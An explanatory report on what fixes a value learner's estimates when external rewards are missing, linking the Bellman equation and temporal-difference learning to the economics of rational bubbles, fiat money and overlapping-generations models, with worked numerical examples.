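# What anchors learned values when a value-learning system receives no external feedback

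## What is a value learner, and what does it mean for it to receive no feedback?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical scores. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action, receives a score and finds itself in a new situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the field as a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions. Such tasks are hard because an action now changes what the agent will face later. For example, a chess program that always captured the most valuable piece available would soon be checkmated. Many systems are therefore value learners, meaning that they keep a running estimate of how good each situation is in the long run and revise it with experience.

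Something outside the learner usually corrects these estimates, such as the result of a game, a person's rating, or a code test. This report covers what happens to the estimates when that correction is missing. The question matters in practice because agents often lose access to their training scores once deployed, and developers now train some language models on the models' own judgements of their answers.

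### Reward, value and the Bellman equation

A state, written s, is a description of the situation the learner is in. The reward r(s) is the immediate external score it receives there. The value function V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward to be had from that state, given its usual way of acting. (Mathematicians use the same name for the exact total that the learner is trying to estimate.)

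Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 is worth 8 if it is one step away, 6.4 at two steps and about 1.1 at ten. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue for ever. A reward of 1 at every step, starting now, adds up to 5 with γ = 0.8, but the total would grow without limit if there were no discounting.

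The total from a state is then the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. Everything after the first term is just the value of the next state, discounted by one step. This gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = r(s) + γ·E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the probability-weighted average over the possible next states. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, call equations of this kind consistency equations. The name fits because each value must be consistent with the reward and with the other values. An assignment of values that satisfies the equation in every state is a self-consistent valuation.

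An invented example shows how this works. A delivery robot moves among a depot (A), a junction (B) and a customer's door (C). From A it always goes to B. From B it goes on to C half the time and turns back to A the other half. At C it receives a reward of 17 and the run ends. A and B pay nothing, and γ is 0.8. The three equations are:

V(A) = 0 + 0.8 × V(B)

V(B) = 0 + 0.8 × (½·V(C) + ½·V(A))

V(C) = 17

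The solution is V(A) = 8, V(B) = 10 and V(C) = 17. As a check on B, the average of 17 and 8 is 12.5, and 0.8 times 12.5 is 10.

Two of the three states give no reward, so all of their value comes from C. Doubling the reward at C doubles all three values. Changing the discount factor to γ = 0.5 lowers the depot's value from 8 to about 2.4, though nothing about the robot's world has changed. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) make the point more generally in *General non-linear Bellman equations*. The equation *defines* the values, so a state has different values under different discount factors. A state's "true" value therefore depends on the reward and γ that somebody chose.

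### Correcting one estimate with another

Solving those equations required the probabilities of each move, which a learner seldom knows. It has to work from experience. One way is to wait until a run is over, add up the rewards that actually came, and move the estimate for each state towards that total. These are Monte Carlo methods. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After every single step it makes this change:

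V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

After the learner leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, its new target for the value of s is r + γV(s′). The temporal-difference error is the gap between this target and the old estimate, and the step size α (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the gap to close. Only r comes from outside. V(s′) is another of the learner's own estimates, and it may be as wrong as the one being corrected. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), its advantage is that the learner can use incomplete sequences of experience.

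The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. Leaving the office, the driver predicts a journey of 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later the car is still stuck in highway traffic, and the driver now expects another 25 minutes, or 50 in all. A Monte Carlo learner has to get home before it can revise the first prediction. A temporal-difference learner immediately moves the 30 towards 50, even though the second prediction hasn't been checked either. This is still sound because half of the new figure is time that has actually passed, and elapsed time serves as the reward in this example.

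As a numerical example of this, suppose the delivery robot's estimates all start at zero, α is 0.5, and the robot happens to travel straight from A to B to C three times in a row.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 3.4 | 12.75 |
| After run 3 | 1.36 | 6.8 | 14.88 |
| Solution of the Bellman equation | 8 | 10 | 17 |

The reward reaches C's estimate in the first run, B's in the second and A's in the third. A's estimate is updated from B's estimate, never directly from the reward of 17. As α gradually shrinks over many runs, including those that turn back at the junction, the estimates settle on 8, 10 and 17.

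The starting zeros were an arbitrary choice, because the chapter's procedure allows any starting values except in the state that ends a run, which must have value zero. As long as rewards keep arriving, the influence of the starting values fades. If every reward is zero, the update still runs, but it uses only the learner's own estimates, and the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = γ·E[V(s′)]. This is mathematically identical to the equation economists use for the price of an asset that pays nothing and that people hold only to resell.

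### What "no feedback" can mean

External feedback is any signal about how good something is that does not come from the learner's own estimates. The signal can still originate inside the machine. In Murphy's diagram of an agent, for instance, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal. A battery gauge inside a robot also supplies external feedback, because changing the robot's value estimates does not change the reading.

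A reward of zero is also different from a missing reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes sparse rewards, which the agent always sees but which are mostly zero, from unobservable rewards, which the agent may earn without seeing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can press a button that makes its rewards visible, but it is penalized while the monitoring is on. The agent does best by walking to the cell with the positive reward without pressing the button, even though it then doesn't see the reward it receives.

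A true report of zero means that a state gives no reward, whereas a missing report leaves the reward unknown. If a programmer fills in missing rewards with zeros, the arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a theorem about V(s) = γ·E[V(s′)] covers both but means something different in each. When the zeros are real rewards, the correct value of every state is zero, but when they are placeholders, the correct values depend on rewards that the learner has not seen.

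People say "no feedback" of three quite different situations.

**The learner never received any feedback.** For example, a warehouse robot could have a perfect map and know where every move leads, but never have had its behavior scored. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward. If some rewards are never visible, the agent cannot tell its actual task from a possibly infinite set of others that differ only in the hidden rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls some problems "hopeless", such as those in which no reward is ever visible.

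Kazemipour and colleagues propose that when some rewards stay hidden, an agent should assume the worst about them. In their example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to an outcome it can never observe, which may be another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. After enough attempts, the agent rules out going left, even when the treasure is there. It ends up with a definite value for going left, but that value comes from its designers' assumption that hidden rewards are bad, rather than from anything it learned about what is there.

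**The learner used to receive feedback, but it stopped.** In the plainest example, from Kazemipour and colleagues, a human supervisor hands out rewards and then leaves. The task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Feedback also stops when sensors break or when the system moves from training to everyday use. This learner is better placed than one that was never scored, because feedback once corrected its estimates. What happens to those estimates now depends on whether the software keeps updating them. Suppose the delivery robot's estimates have reached 8, 10 and 17 when its supervisor leaves. If it stops updating, it keeps those numbers. If it continues, with α still at 0.5 and a zero in place of each missing score, its next visit to C cuts 17 to 8.5, and the estimates for B and then A fall later, even though the customer wants the parcel as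 much as before.

**The learner's own judgements took the place of feedback.** In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, a program that produces text, to answer questions. They had the model attempt each question many times (64 in their main experiments) and treated its most common answer as if it were correct. Each attempt that matched this answer earned a reward of 1, and every other attempt earned 0. For example, if 40 of the 64 attempts give the answer 12, those 40 earn the reward even if 12 is wrong.

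The lack of feedback is easy to overlook in this last situation because every answer still receives a number. It is also hard to repair from within. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that if the majority leans towards a wrong answer, that bias is generally impossible to identify without external supervision. Such training can still improve a model, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when it works as unsettled.

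A model trained without human labels can still receive external feedback. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) distinguishes external rewards from intrinsic ones, which a model generates alone from its confidence or from agreement among its attempts. A reward for correctly predicting the next words of an existing document is external because the document's wording does not depend on the model, even though no person grades the predictions.

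### Three activities under one name

The phrase "value learning" is ambiguous. So far it has meant working out what a reward supplied by somebody else adds up to over time. In the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, it more often means finding out what people value. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a strong version, in which an explicit utility function, a numerical score for how good outcomes are, is learned from human behaviour and an AI system maximises it. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, which reasons backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. A system that learned what people care about could do better on their behalf than one that merely imitated them, which could at best match them. But people make mistakes, so the system needs a good model of human error to infer what a person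 wanted from what they did, a difficulty the essay's author takes up in the discussion beneath it.

Training a model on its own verdicts is a third activity, with no given reward to add up and no human behaviour to interpret. The procedure grades the model's answers and derives the grades from those same answers.

All three appear below, and a result about one does not automatically hold for another. For example, Belomestny and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and γ below 1, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution for a given reward and way of acting. The theorem takes the reward as given, so it does not help someone trying to infer a reward from behaviour that many different goals may fit. It also does not apply directly to the model that votes on its own answers, because that model need not contain a value function and its training rewards agreement with its own most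 common answer, which is a different kind of consistency. Similarly, the connection to asset prices is an identity for a value learner whose rewards are all zero, but only an analogy for the other two.

The same three questions still arise for each of them. Is there one self-consistent valuation, or are there many? If there are many, something other than consistency must select among them, and whatever does so is the anchor. Does the valuation last, or does it drift without any outside cause? Is it good, judged by the rewards or wishes that the learner can no longer observe? A learner can do well on one question and badly on another. The delivery robot that stopped updating will hold a single, stable set of values for as long as it runs, but those values will be out of date once the customer moves house.

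## How can an asset that pays nothing have a price?

A banknote pays no interest, and no central bank will exchange it for gold. Economists call this fiat money. People still give up goods and labour for it because they expect others to do the same later. Notes also make payments convenient, and governments accept them for taxes. Economists set those uses aside when they study pure bubbles, which are positive prices on assets that pay nothing and have no use besides resale. They ask whether the expectation of resale could support a price by itself.

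### The pricing equation

Suppose an investor can either lend money safely or buy an asset. A loan of 1 returns R after one period, so R = 1.05 means 5% interest. The asset costs p(t) now. One period later its owner collects a dividend d(t+1) and can resell it for p(t+1). If the asset offered more on average than the loan, investors would borrow to buy it and bid up its price. If it offered less, its owners would sell. The price settles only when the two returns match:

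p(t) = E[p(t+1) + d(t+1)] / R

This assumes that investors care only about the average return and all make the same forecasts.

The match with the Bellman equation is exact whether or not the asset pays dividends. If W(t) = p(t) + d(t) is the asset's value just before it pays its dividend, then W(t) = d(t) + (1/R)·E[W(t+1)], where the dividend corresponds to the reward and 1/R to γ.

The price on the right-hand side depends in turn on the price one period later. Substituting for it again and again, T times in all, gives

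p(t) = E[d(t+1)]/R + E[d(t+2)]/R² + … + E[d(t+T)]/Rᵀ + E[p(t+T)]/Rᵀ

As T grows, the dividend terms add up to the asset's fundamental value, the present value of everything it will pay out. The last term is the part of the price that comes only from resale. Hirano and Toda (2025), in *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets*, define the bubble as the limit of that term as T goes to infinity. The bubble b(t) satisfies b(t) = E[b(t+1)]/R, so it must grow by a factor of R each period on average.

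If a bond pays 5 a year forever and R = 1.05, its fundamental value is 100, and a constant price of 100 satisfies the equation. A price of 101 also satisfies it, as long as buyers expect a price of 101.05 next year. The extra 1 earns no dividends, so it can match the return on a loan only by growing at 5% a year.

When d is always zero, the fundamental value is zero and the whole price is a bubble. A token that costs 1 today must cost 1.05 after one period and about 131 after 100 periods. If it costs 2 today, it must cost about 263 after 100 periods. A price that stays at zero forever is also a solution, but the price can't be negative because an owner could throw the token away. Any starting price of zero or more therefore gives a path on which each price is consistent with the next.

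This is indeterminacy, the existence of many equilibria with nothing in the model to select one. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, attributes it to having two unknowns in each period, the current price and its expected change, but only one condition to determine them. The theorem that the Bellman equation has a single solution when there are finitely many states does not apply here, because a price may depend on the date. Each date is then a separate state, and there are infinitely many dates.

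### Bubbles that burst

A price that rises by 5% a year for ever looks nothing like a real market. But the equation only restricts the average, and Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson used this freedom in 1982 to build a bubble that bursts. In its simplest form, the bubble survives each period with probability q and otherwise falls to zero. To keep the average right, it has to grow faster for as long as it lasts:

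b(t+1) = (R/q)·b(t) with probability q, and 0 with probability 1 − q

With R = 1.05 and q = 0.9, a surviving bubble grows by about 16.7% per period instead of 5%. The extra growth compensates buyers for the risk of a crash. A token that starts at a price of 1 lasts ten periods on average. It has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten, and if it does, its price will be about 4.67.

The expected price after 100 periods is still about 131, but the token has only a roughly 1 in 38,000 chance of still having value by then. If it does, its price will be almost 5 million; otherwise, it will be zero. The buyers' valuations are self-consistent throughout, even though the buyers know that the token will almost certainly become worthless.

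A burst bubble cannot start again. If b(t) is zero, the expected value of b(t+1) must also be zero, and since the bubble is never negative, b(t+1) must be zero for certain. In *Rational Inflationary Bubbles*, Diba and Grossman (1986) applied this reasoning to the general price level and concluded that a bubble there must have existed since the money was first issued. It may shrink from time to time without reaching zero. The same reasoning applies to an asset that owners can discard.

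### A known last date

Suppose everybody knows that shops will stop accepting the token after period 100. Nobody will pay anything for it in period 100, because there is no later buyer. A buyer in period 99 would then have nobody to sell to, so the price is zero in that period too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the price is zero today, whether the last date is a hundred or a million periods away.

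Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, proved more generally that an asset with a last trading date never costs more than its fundamental value. This argument doesn't apply to the bursting bubble, even though the bubble is almost sure to end. At every date before it bursts there is some chance of one more resale, so there is no final period from which to work backwards.

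*Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes a test for rational bubbles that Stefano Giglio and colleagues devised in 2016. In Britain and Singapore, some homes come with leases that run for hundreds of years, while similar homes nearby have no end date. A rational bubble could inflate the price of the homes with no end date, but not the price of the leases. Living in a house several centuries from now is worth almost nothing today, so without a bubble the two should cost the same.

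Homes on leases lasting centuries cost the same as homes owned outright, even during the housing boom of the mid-2000s. This is good evidence against a rational bubble in those housing markets, but only if buyers work backwards from the end of the lease, centuries away. Prices would also match if buyers ignored that date. Some economists have therefore turned to models in which buyers are less than fully rational.

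### The transversality condition

Without a last date, something else has to exclude the bubble. The transversality condition is the requirement that the discounted price far in the future shrinks to zero:

E[p(t+T)]/Rᵀ → 0 as T → ∞

The token that rises from 1 to 131 violates the condition. Discounting 131 over 100 periods at 5% gives 1 again, and the token's price at every other date also discounts to 1. Imposing the condition rules out every bubble, but only because it amounts to assuming there is no bubble. According to the Australian survey, economists regularly assume the condition, mostly without an independent justification.

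A justification has to come from what traders want. Consider somebody who lives for ever and never permanently sells the token. On paper this person gets richer without limit, but they get no enjoyment from wealth they never spend. They would be better off selling some of it and consuming the proceeds. So a person who plans sensibly over an infinite future will not hold an overvalued asset for ever, but if the number of people is finite, somebody would have to keep coming back to hold it.

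Tirole used two traders, A and B, to show the conflict. An asset pays 1 in each period and the discount factor is ½, so the asset is worth 1, but its price in period t is 1 + 2ᵗ. A sells to B for 2, B sells back for 3, A sells again for 5, then B for 9, and so on. Each trade looks fair by itself. For instance, B pays 2, then collects a dividend of 1 and resells for 3 in the next period, and that 4 discounted by ½ is worth the 2 B paid.

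Over the whole future, the traders' plans cannot both succeed. A can secure a gain of 2 by selling once and leaving, and B can secure at least 0 by leaving after a sale. These gains add up to at least 2, but the asset's dividends are worth only 1 in total. Each trader is counting on the other to be there when they want to quit. Tirole concluded that bubbles of this kind "rely on the myopia of traders", who compare today's price only with the next one. When a finite number of traders plan over the whole future, the price equals the fundamental value.

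The result changes if new traders keep arriving. Tirole noted that if A sells to a newcomer, who sells to another newcomer, and so on without end, A gains 2 and everyone else breaks even, because each buyer can resell the asset.

Economics offers no direct guidance about value learners here. The Bellman equation compares each value only with the next one, exactly as asset pricing does. But Tirole's reason for excluding bubbles does not apply to a learner's estimates, because they have no owners who might decide to sell and leave.

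### A small economy with money

The standard setting with an endless supply of newcomers is the overlapping-generations model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1958. Each person lives for two periods, so every period has both young and old people. In an example with invented numbers, each person receives 3 units of food when young and 1 when old, and food spoils if kept. People would like to move some food from youth to old age, but the young cannot lend to the old, who will die before they can repay.

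There is also a fixed stock of paper money, which the old hold at the start. Let m(t) be its real value, the amount of food per young person that the whole stock buys. Each young person gives m(t) units of food to the old in exchange for money and eats the remaining 3 − m(t). Next period, they sell the money to the next generation and eat 1 + m(t+1).

How much are the young willing to pay? Assume log utility, so that a person's satisfaction is the logarithm of food eaten when young plus the logarithm of food eaten when old. One more unit of food is then worth 1 divided by the amount already eaten. Spending a unit on money costs the buyer 1/(3 − m(t)) in satisfaction today. It brings m(t+1)/m(t) units in old age, each worth 1/(1 + m(t+1)). The buyer stops when cost and benefit are equal:

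1/(3 − m(t)) = [m(t+1)/m(t)] × 1/(1 + m(t+1))

Rearranging this gives

m(t+1) = m(t) / (3 − 2m(t))

If m starts at 0 or 1, it stays there forever. At m = 0 nobody accepts money, and at m = 1 money keeps its value. The table shows the path of m from four starting points.

| Period | Start at 0 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 1 | Start at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.03 |
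| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.036 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.012 | 1 | 5.05 (impossible) |

The path that starts at 1.01 fails in period 4, when the young would have to pay 5.05 units of food for the money but have only 3. The generation before them can foresee this and will not pay 1.36. Each earlier generation refuses for the same reason, so the path cannot start. Every path that starts above 1 eventually fails in the same way.

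Nothing comparable happens when the starting value is below 1. The path from 0.5 is a full equilibrium, even though money loses at least half its value in every period. The young expect this loss but still buy some money, because otherwise they would have only 1 unit of food in old age. Each starting value between 0 and 1 has its own equilibrium path, on which every generation forecasts correctly and the value of money falls toward zero. Hirano and Toda credit David Gale with the general finding, in 1973, that a steady state with valuable money coexists with a continuum of equilibria in which its value fades away.

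The fading paths are bubbles too, like the steady one. Money pays no dividend on any of them, so any positive price is above fundamental value. The fading paths also violate the transversality condition. The interest rate in this economy is the return on money. On a fading path that return is below 1, so discounting a small future price at that rate gives today's price.

The path the economy follows affects how well off people are. If money stays worth 1, everybody eats 2 units when young and 2 when old. Without money they eat 3 and then 1, which they like less. If money starts at 0.5, the first generation eats 2.5 and then 1.25, the next eats 2.75 and then 1.1, and later generations get ever closer to 3 and 1. All these outcomes are equally self-consistent. A government could rule out the paths on which money loses its value by promising to buy the money back at a minimum price, but that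 promise would be an anchor from outside the market.

Correct foresight also makes the steady state with valuable money unstable. From any positive start, 1/m(t) = 1 + 3ᵗ·(1/m(0) − 1), so any deviation of 1/m from 1 triples each period. If people instead forecast from past prices, the steady state with valuable money can become the stable one.

If there are two kinds of worthless note, red and blue, the equilibrium with a total value of 1 does not determine how that value is divided between them. Red notes could be worth 0.7 and blue ones 0.3, or the reverse. Tirole (1985) showed in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* that the division can even shift at random, so that individual prices fluctuate while total savings and everybody's consumption stay the same.

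This economy resembles a value learner less closely than the pricing equation did. The return on money here changes with the price of money, because people's desire to save changes too. A learner's γ is set in advance by a programmer and doesn't depend on the learner's estimates. The continuum of equilibria between 0 and 1 is therefore proven only for the economy, and is just an analogy for what might happen in a learner.

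### Why the interest rate has to be low

Money has value in this example because people are willing to save even at a large loss. Without money, a young person eats 3 and an old one eats 1, so a young person would give up one unit today for as little as a third of a unit in old age. The interest factor without money is therefore R = 1/3. The economy does not grow, so its growth factor is G = 1. The bubble can exist only if R is below G, as it is here.

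If the endowments are reversed, so that people receive 1 when young and 3 when old, they would rather borrow than save, and R without money is 3. The same derivation gives m(t+1) = 3m(t)/(1 − 2m(t)). Even if the value of money starts at 0.01, it has to rise to 0.03, 0.10, 0.36 and then about 4, but the young have only 1 unit to spend. No positive starting value works, so money is worthless in the only equilibrium.

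Growth matters because a bubble has to grow at the interest rate, while its buyers can pay only out of their incomes. Suppose R is 1.05, incomes grow by 2% per period, and the bubble begins at 1% of the income of the young. After about 160 periods, it would cost more than the young earn. Everybody can foresee that date, so the argument from a known last date rules out the bubble from the start. If incomes grew by 5% or more, the bubble would never outgrow them.

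Caballero's *Bubbles and Speculation* uses an even simpler economy to explain why a low interest rate points to a shortage of good ways to save. Young people save their whole income and eat only when old. For example, suppose storage preserves goods without adding to them, and incomes grow by 2% each period. When the old take 100 units out of storage, the young put 102 in. More goes in than comes out in every period, forever, and nobody eats the difference. A bubble replaces this wasteful form of saving. If the young instead gave their 102 units to the old in exchange for a worthless object, the old would eat 102 units, and the young could expect to sell the object for 2% more when they are old.

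Tirole extended this in 1985 to an economy that produces goods with machines and other capital. When the interest rate without bubbles is above the growth rate, the only equilibrium has no bubble. When it is below, assets that pay nothing can start with any total value from zero up to some maximum. If the bubble starts at the maximum, it grows in line with the economy and saving is efficient. If it starts at a lower positive value, it shrinks toward zero relative to the economy. It can't start above the maximum, because it would eventually absorb more savings than people have.

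Without the asset, the starting amount of capital determines the whole future of this economy. *Global Characterization of Equilibria in Tirole's (1985) Model with a Dividend-Paying Asset* (Pham and Toda, 2025) points out that adding the asset introduces a starting price that nothing in the past determines. Pham and Toda also found a mistake in the part of Tirole's classification that covers dividend-paying assets, but their *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* says that his results on assets that pay no dividends are valid.

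### How special are these conditions?

An asset that pays nothing can have a price even without a constant stream of newcomers. Hirano and Toda review a model by Truman Bewley in which two people live forever and cannot borrow, and each has a good year when the other has a bad one. As an invented example, suppose income is 3 in good years and 1 in bad ones, both people have log utility, and they weight next year's utility at 0.9 of this year's. Then there is an equilibrium in which a token that pays nothing always has a price of about 0.89. The person having a good year buys the token, then sells it a year later to be able to consume more in the bad year.

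This does not contradict Tirole's 1982 result, because his traders could borrow and lend as much as they liked. Here each person holds the token every second year for ever but always spends it the next year, so nobody builds up wealth they never use. The token serves a purpose that loans would serve in an economy with better credit.

Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford examined a wide range of such economies in *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (1997). Their central result, as Hirano and Toda summarise it, is that no bubble can exist in an economy of rational people if dividends make up a non-negligible share of its total resources.

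The rough argument starts by assuming that dividends always make up at least 1% of the economy's resources. The present value of those dividends must be finite, or nobody could afford the assets that pay them. The present value of all the economy's resources is at most a hundred times as large, so it is finite too. The discounted value of resources in the distant future must therefore be close to zero. A bubble can never be larger than those resources, so its discounted value must also shrink to zero, and the transversality condition holds.

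Santos and Woodford called the conditions for bubbles "relatively fragile", even in well-known models of money. *Why Bubbles Occur* notes that the supply of the asset must also be limited, since anyone who could print tokens at no cost and sell them for 1 would keep printing. Selling borrowed tokens must be hard too. These conditions make pure bubbles an unlikely explanation for most asset prices, but the indeterminacy remains where they hold, as in the economy with endowments of 3 and 1.

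### What "rational" means here

A rational bubble need not rise sharply or crash. Money that is worth 1 in every period is an example. In everyday speech, a bubble is a price that shoots up because people act irrationally and then crashes, but even steep rises don't always end in a crash. *Why Bubbles Occur* cites a study of 40 steep rises in the share prices of American industries. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% within two years, while in the other 19 they kept rising on average.

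The word "rational" refers to the buyers. They know that the asset pays nothing, their forecasts are right on average, and each does as well as possible given what the others do. In most of these models, they also share the same information. According to the Chicago review, models in which people disagree about an asset's prospects explain historical booms better, and people can disagree without being irrational. Models with shared information are useful here because they show that the price is undetermined even without mistakes or disagreement among buyers.

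Rationality in this sense therefore requires little. The price need not reflect anything the asset provides, and the outcome need not be good, since an economy in which nobody accepts money also meets the requirement. Rationality also doesn't give buyers a way to work out the price. In the economy with endowments of 3 and 1, a young person can know everybody's income and tastes exactly and still be unable to deduce whether money will be worth 1, 0.25 or nothing next period. That depends on what the next generation will expect, which depends in turn on what the generation after them will expect.

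## Without rewards, how many valuations are self-consistent?

When every reward is zero, the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = γ·E[V(s′)], and when every dividend is zero, the pricing equation becomes p(t) = E[p(t+1)]/R. As already noted, these are the same equation with γ = 1/R, so a learner with γ = 0.8 solves the same equation as an investor who could earn 25% interest elsewhere. Any solution of one is also a solution of the other, as long as the "state" of the market includes everything the price may depend on, including the date.

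Counting the solutions without rewards also gives the count with rewards. Suppose two valuations, V and W, both satisfy the Bellman equation for the same rewards and the same way of acting. If we subtract one equation from the other, the rewards cancel:

V(s) − W(s) = γ·E[V(s′) − W(s′)]

The difference between them therefore solves the reward-free equation. Every self-consistent valuation is the true total of future rewards plus some reward-free solution, just as every price is a fundamental value plus a bubble. If zero is the only reward-free solution, the rewards determine all the values. (The cancellation fails when the learner also picks its best action in each state, and some of the cases below depend on that.)

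### Finitely many states, with discounting

With finitely many states and γ below 1, the only self-consistent valuation is V = 0 everywhere. If M is the largest absolute value of V in any state, then every state's value is γ times an average of values no further than M from zero, so it is at most γM from zero. This includes the state where V is furthest from zero, so M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be zero.

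The delivery robot gives a numerical example of this. Suppose it now returns to the depot after each visit to the customer's door, and no state gives a reward. Then V(C) = 0.8·V(A), and V(B) = 0.4·V(C) + 0.4·V(A) = 0.72·V(A). Since V(A) = 0.8·V(B), the depot's value must equal 0.576 times itself, so it must be zero, and the other two values must be zero as well. Without rewards, a state can get value only from the states that follow it, and with only three states, these soon lead back to the starting state, with discounting shrinking the value along the way.

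A learner with these values has no preference among actions, because every action leads to a state worth zero. If the zero rewards only stand in for missing scores, the learner may be wrong about the value of every state, even though its valuation is the only self-consistent one.

When γ is close to 1, meaning the learner looks far ahead, its values can be almost self-consistent and still far from zero. The inequality behind Belomestny and colleagues' proof also covers valuations that satisfy the equation only approximately. If the two sides differ by at most ε in every state, no value can be further than ε/(1 − γ) from zero. With ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.005 when γ = 0.8 and 1 when γ = 0.999. A learner with γ = 0.999 reaches the limit if it assigns 1 to every state, because the two sides then differ by exactly 0.001.

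### An endless chain of states

Now suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, each leads to the next, and none gives a reward. The equation becomes V(n) = γ·V(n+1), so each value must be 1/γ times the one before:

V(n) = c·γ^(−n)

Any number c works as the value of state 0. With γ = 0.8 and c = 1, the values starting from state 0 are 1, 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 and so on. State 10 is worth about 9.3 and state 100 about 4.9 billion. The earlier proof does not apply because no state's value is furthest from zero.

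This solution is a pure bubble, and the token price that rose from 1 to 131 is the same solution with γ = 1/1.05. Unlike the token's price, a learner's c can be negative, in which case every state is bad only because the next one is worse.

An endless chain is easy to create by accident, since any learner whose state includes a clock that never resets has one. Other infinite sets of states leave even more freedom. In an invented example, a robot in an endless corridor moves one step left or right with equal probability, and γ is again 0.8. The value at position n must satisfy V(n) = 0.4·V(n−1) + 0.4·V(n+1), and V(n) = a·2ⁿ + b·2^(−n) is a solution for any a and b. The first term grows to the right and the second to the left. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* that a continuum of finite solutions is possible in general when there are infinitely many states,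 even with discounting.

Limiting the size of the values removes all these bubbles. If every value on the chain must be within K of zero, then c must be within K·γⁿ of zero for every n. Since K·γⁿ approaches zero as n grows, c must be zero. The transversality condition, which requires the discounted value γⁿ·V(n) to approach zero, has the same effect, because on the chain that discounted value equals c at every state.

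A designer can justify the limit better than economists can usually justify transversality. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, no discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ is 0.8, so any estimate above 5 must be wrong. But the designer has to know the bound on rewards, which is not part of the reward-free equation. Computer hardware also sets a limit, but it is too high to help in practice. With γ = 0.8 and c = 1, the values exceed the range of the standard 64-bit number format only around state 3,180.

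### No discounting

Setting γ = 1 corresponds to an interest rate of zero. Each state's value is then the average of the values that may come next, with no discounting. Money that keeps its value for ever, as in one equilibrium of the economy of young and old people, is one solution. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) gives the smallest example, in which a single state leads back to itself with zero reward. Its Bellman equation is J(s) = J(s), so J(s) can be any real number.

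When there are finitely many states, call a set of states closed if the process never leaves it and can get from any state in it to any other. All the states in a closed set must have the same value. The state with the largest value has a value equal to the average of the values that may follow. None of those is larger, so they must all equal it. The same argument applies to the states after those, and so on through the whole set. The shared value can be any number, chosen independently for each closed set.

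The values of the closed sets determine the values of all other states. With finitely many states, the process is certain to enter a closed set eventually, so the value of an outside state is the average of the closed sets' values, weighted by the probability of ending up in each. The equation therefore leaves exactly one free number per closed set.

### End states as anchors

Consider a random walk on five states in a row, numbered 0 to 4. From the three middle states the process moves left or right with equal probability, and at either end it stops. Each end is a closed set, so there are two free numbers. Suppose somebody sets V(0) = 0 and V(4) = 1. The remaining equations are:

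V(1) = ½·V(2)

V(2) = ½·V(1) + ½·V(3)

V(3) = ½·V(2) + ½

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives V(2) = ½·V(2) + ¼, so V(2) = 1/2, V(1) = 1/4 and V(3) = 3/4. The value of each middle state is the probability of finishing at the right-hand end from that state.

The two end values are the anchor here, and they would also determine every other value in a row of a thousand states. They don't have to be good values. If somebody sets the ends to −5 and 3, the middle states become −3, −1 and 1, and this valuation is just as self-consistent.

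End values can also anchor a learner that discounts if the programmer holds them fixed instead of applying the equation to them. The table compares three versions of the walk.

| | V(0) | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends held at 0 and 1, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ends held at 0 and 1, γ = 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Ends follow the equation too, γ = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

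With discounting, the influence of the right-hand end fades with distance but still reaches every middle state. If the ends must also satisfy the reward-free equation, they no longer have fixed values that can influence the middle states.

The same idea applies to the values of partial answers. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025), in *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study logic puzzles in which a program sets one yes-or-no variable after another. A partial answer should have value 1 if it can be completed to solve the puzzle, and 0 otherwise. Its value must therefore equal the larger of the values of the two answers it can lead to next. That condition alone also holds if every value is 1 or every value is 0. Checking complete answers removes the ambiguity, because the value of every partial answer can then be worked out backwards from them.

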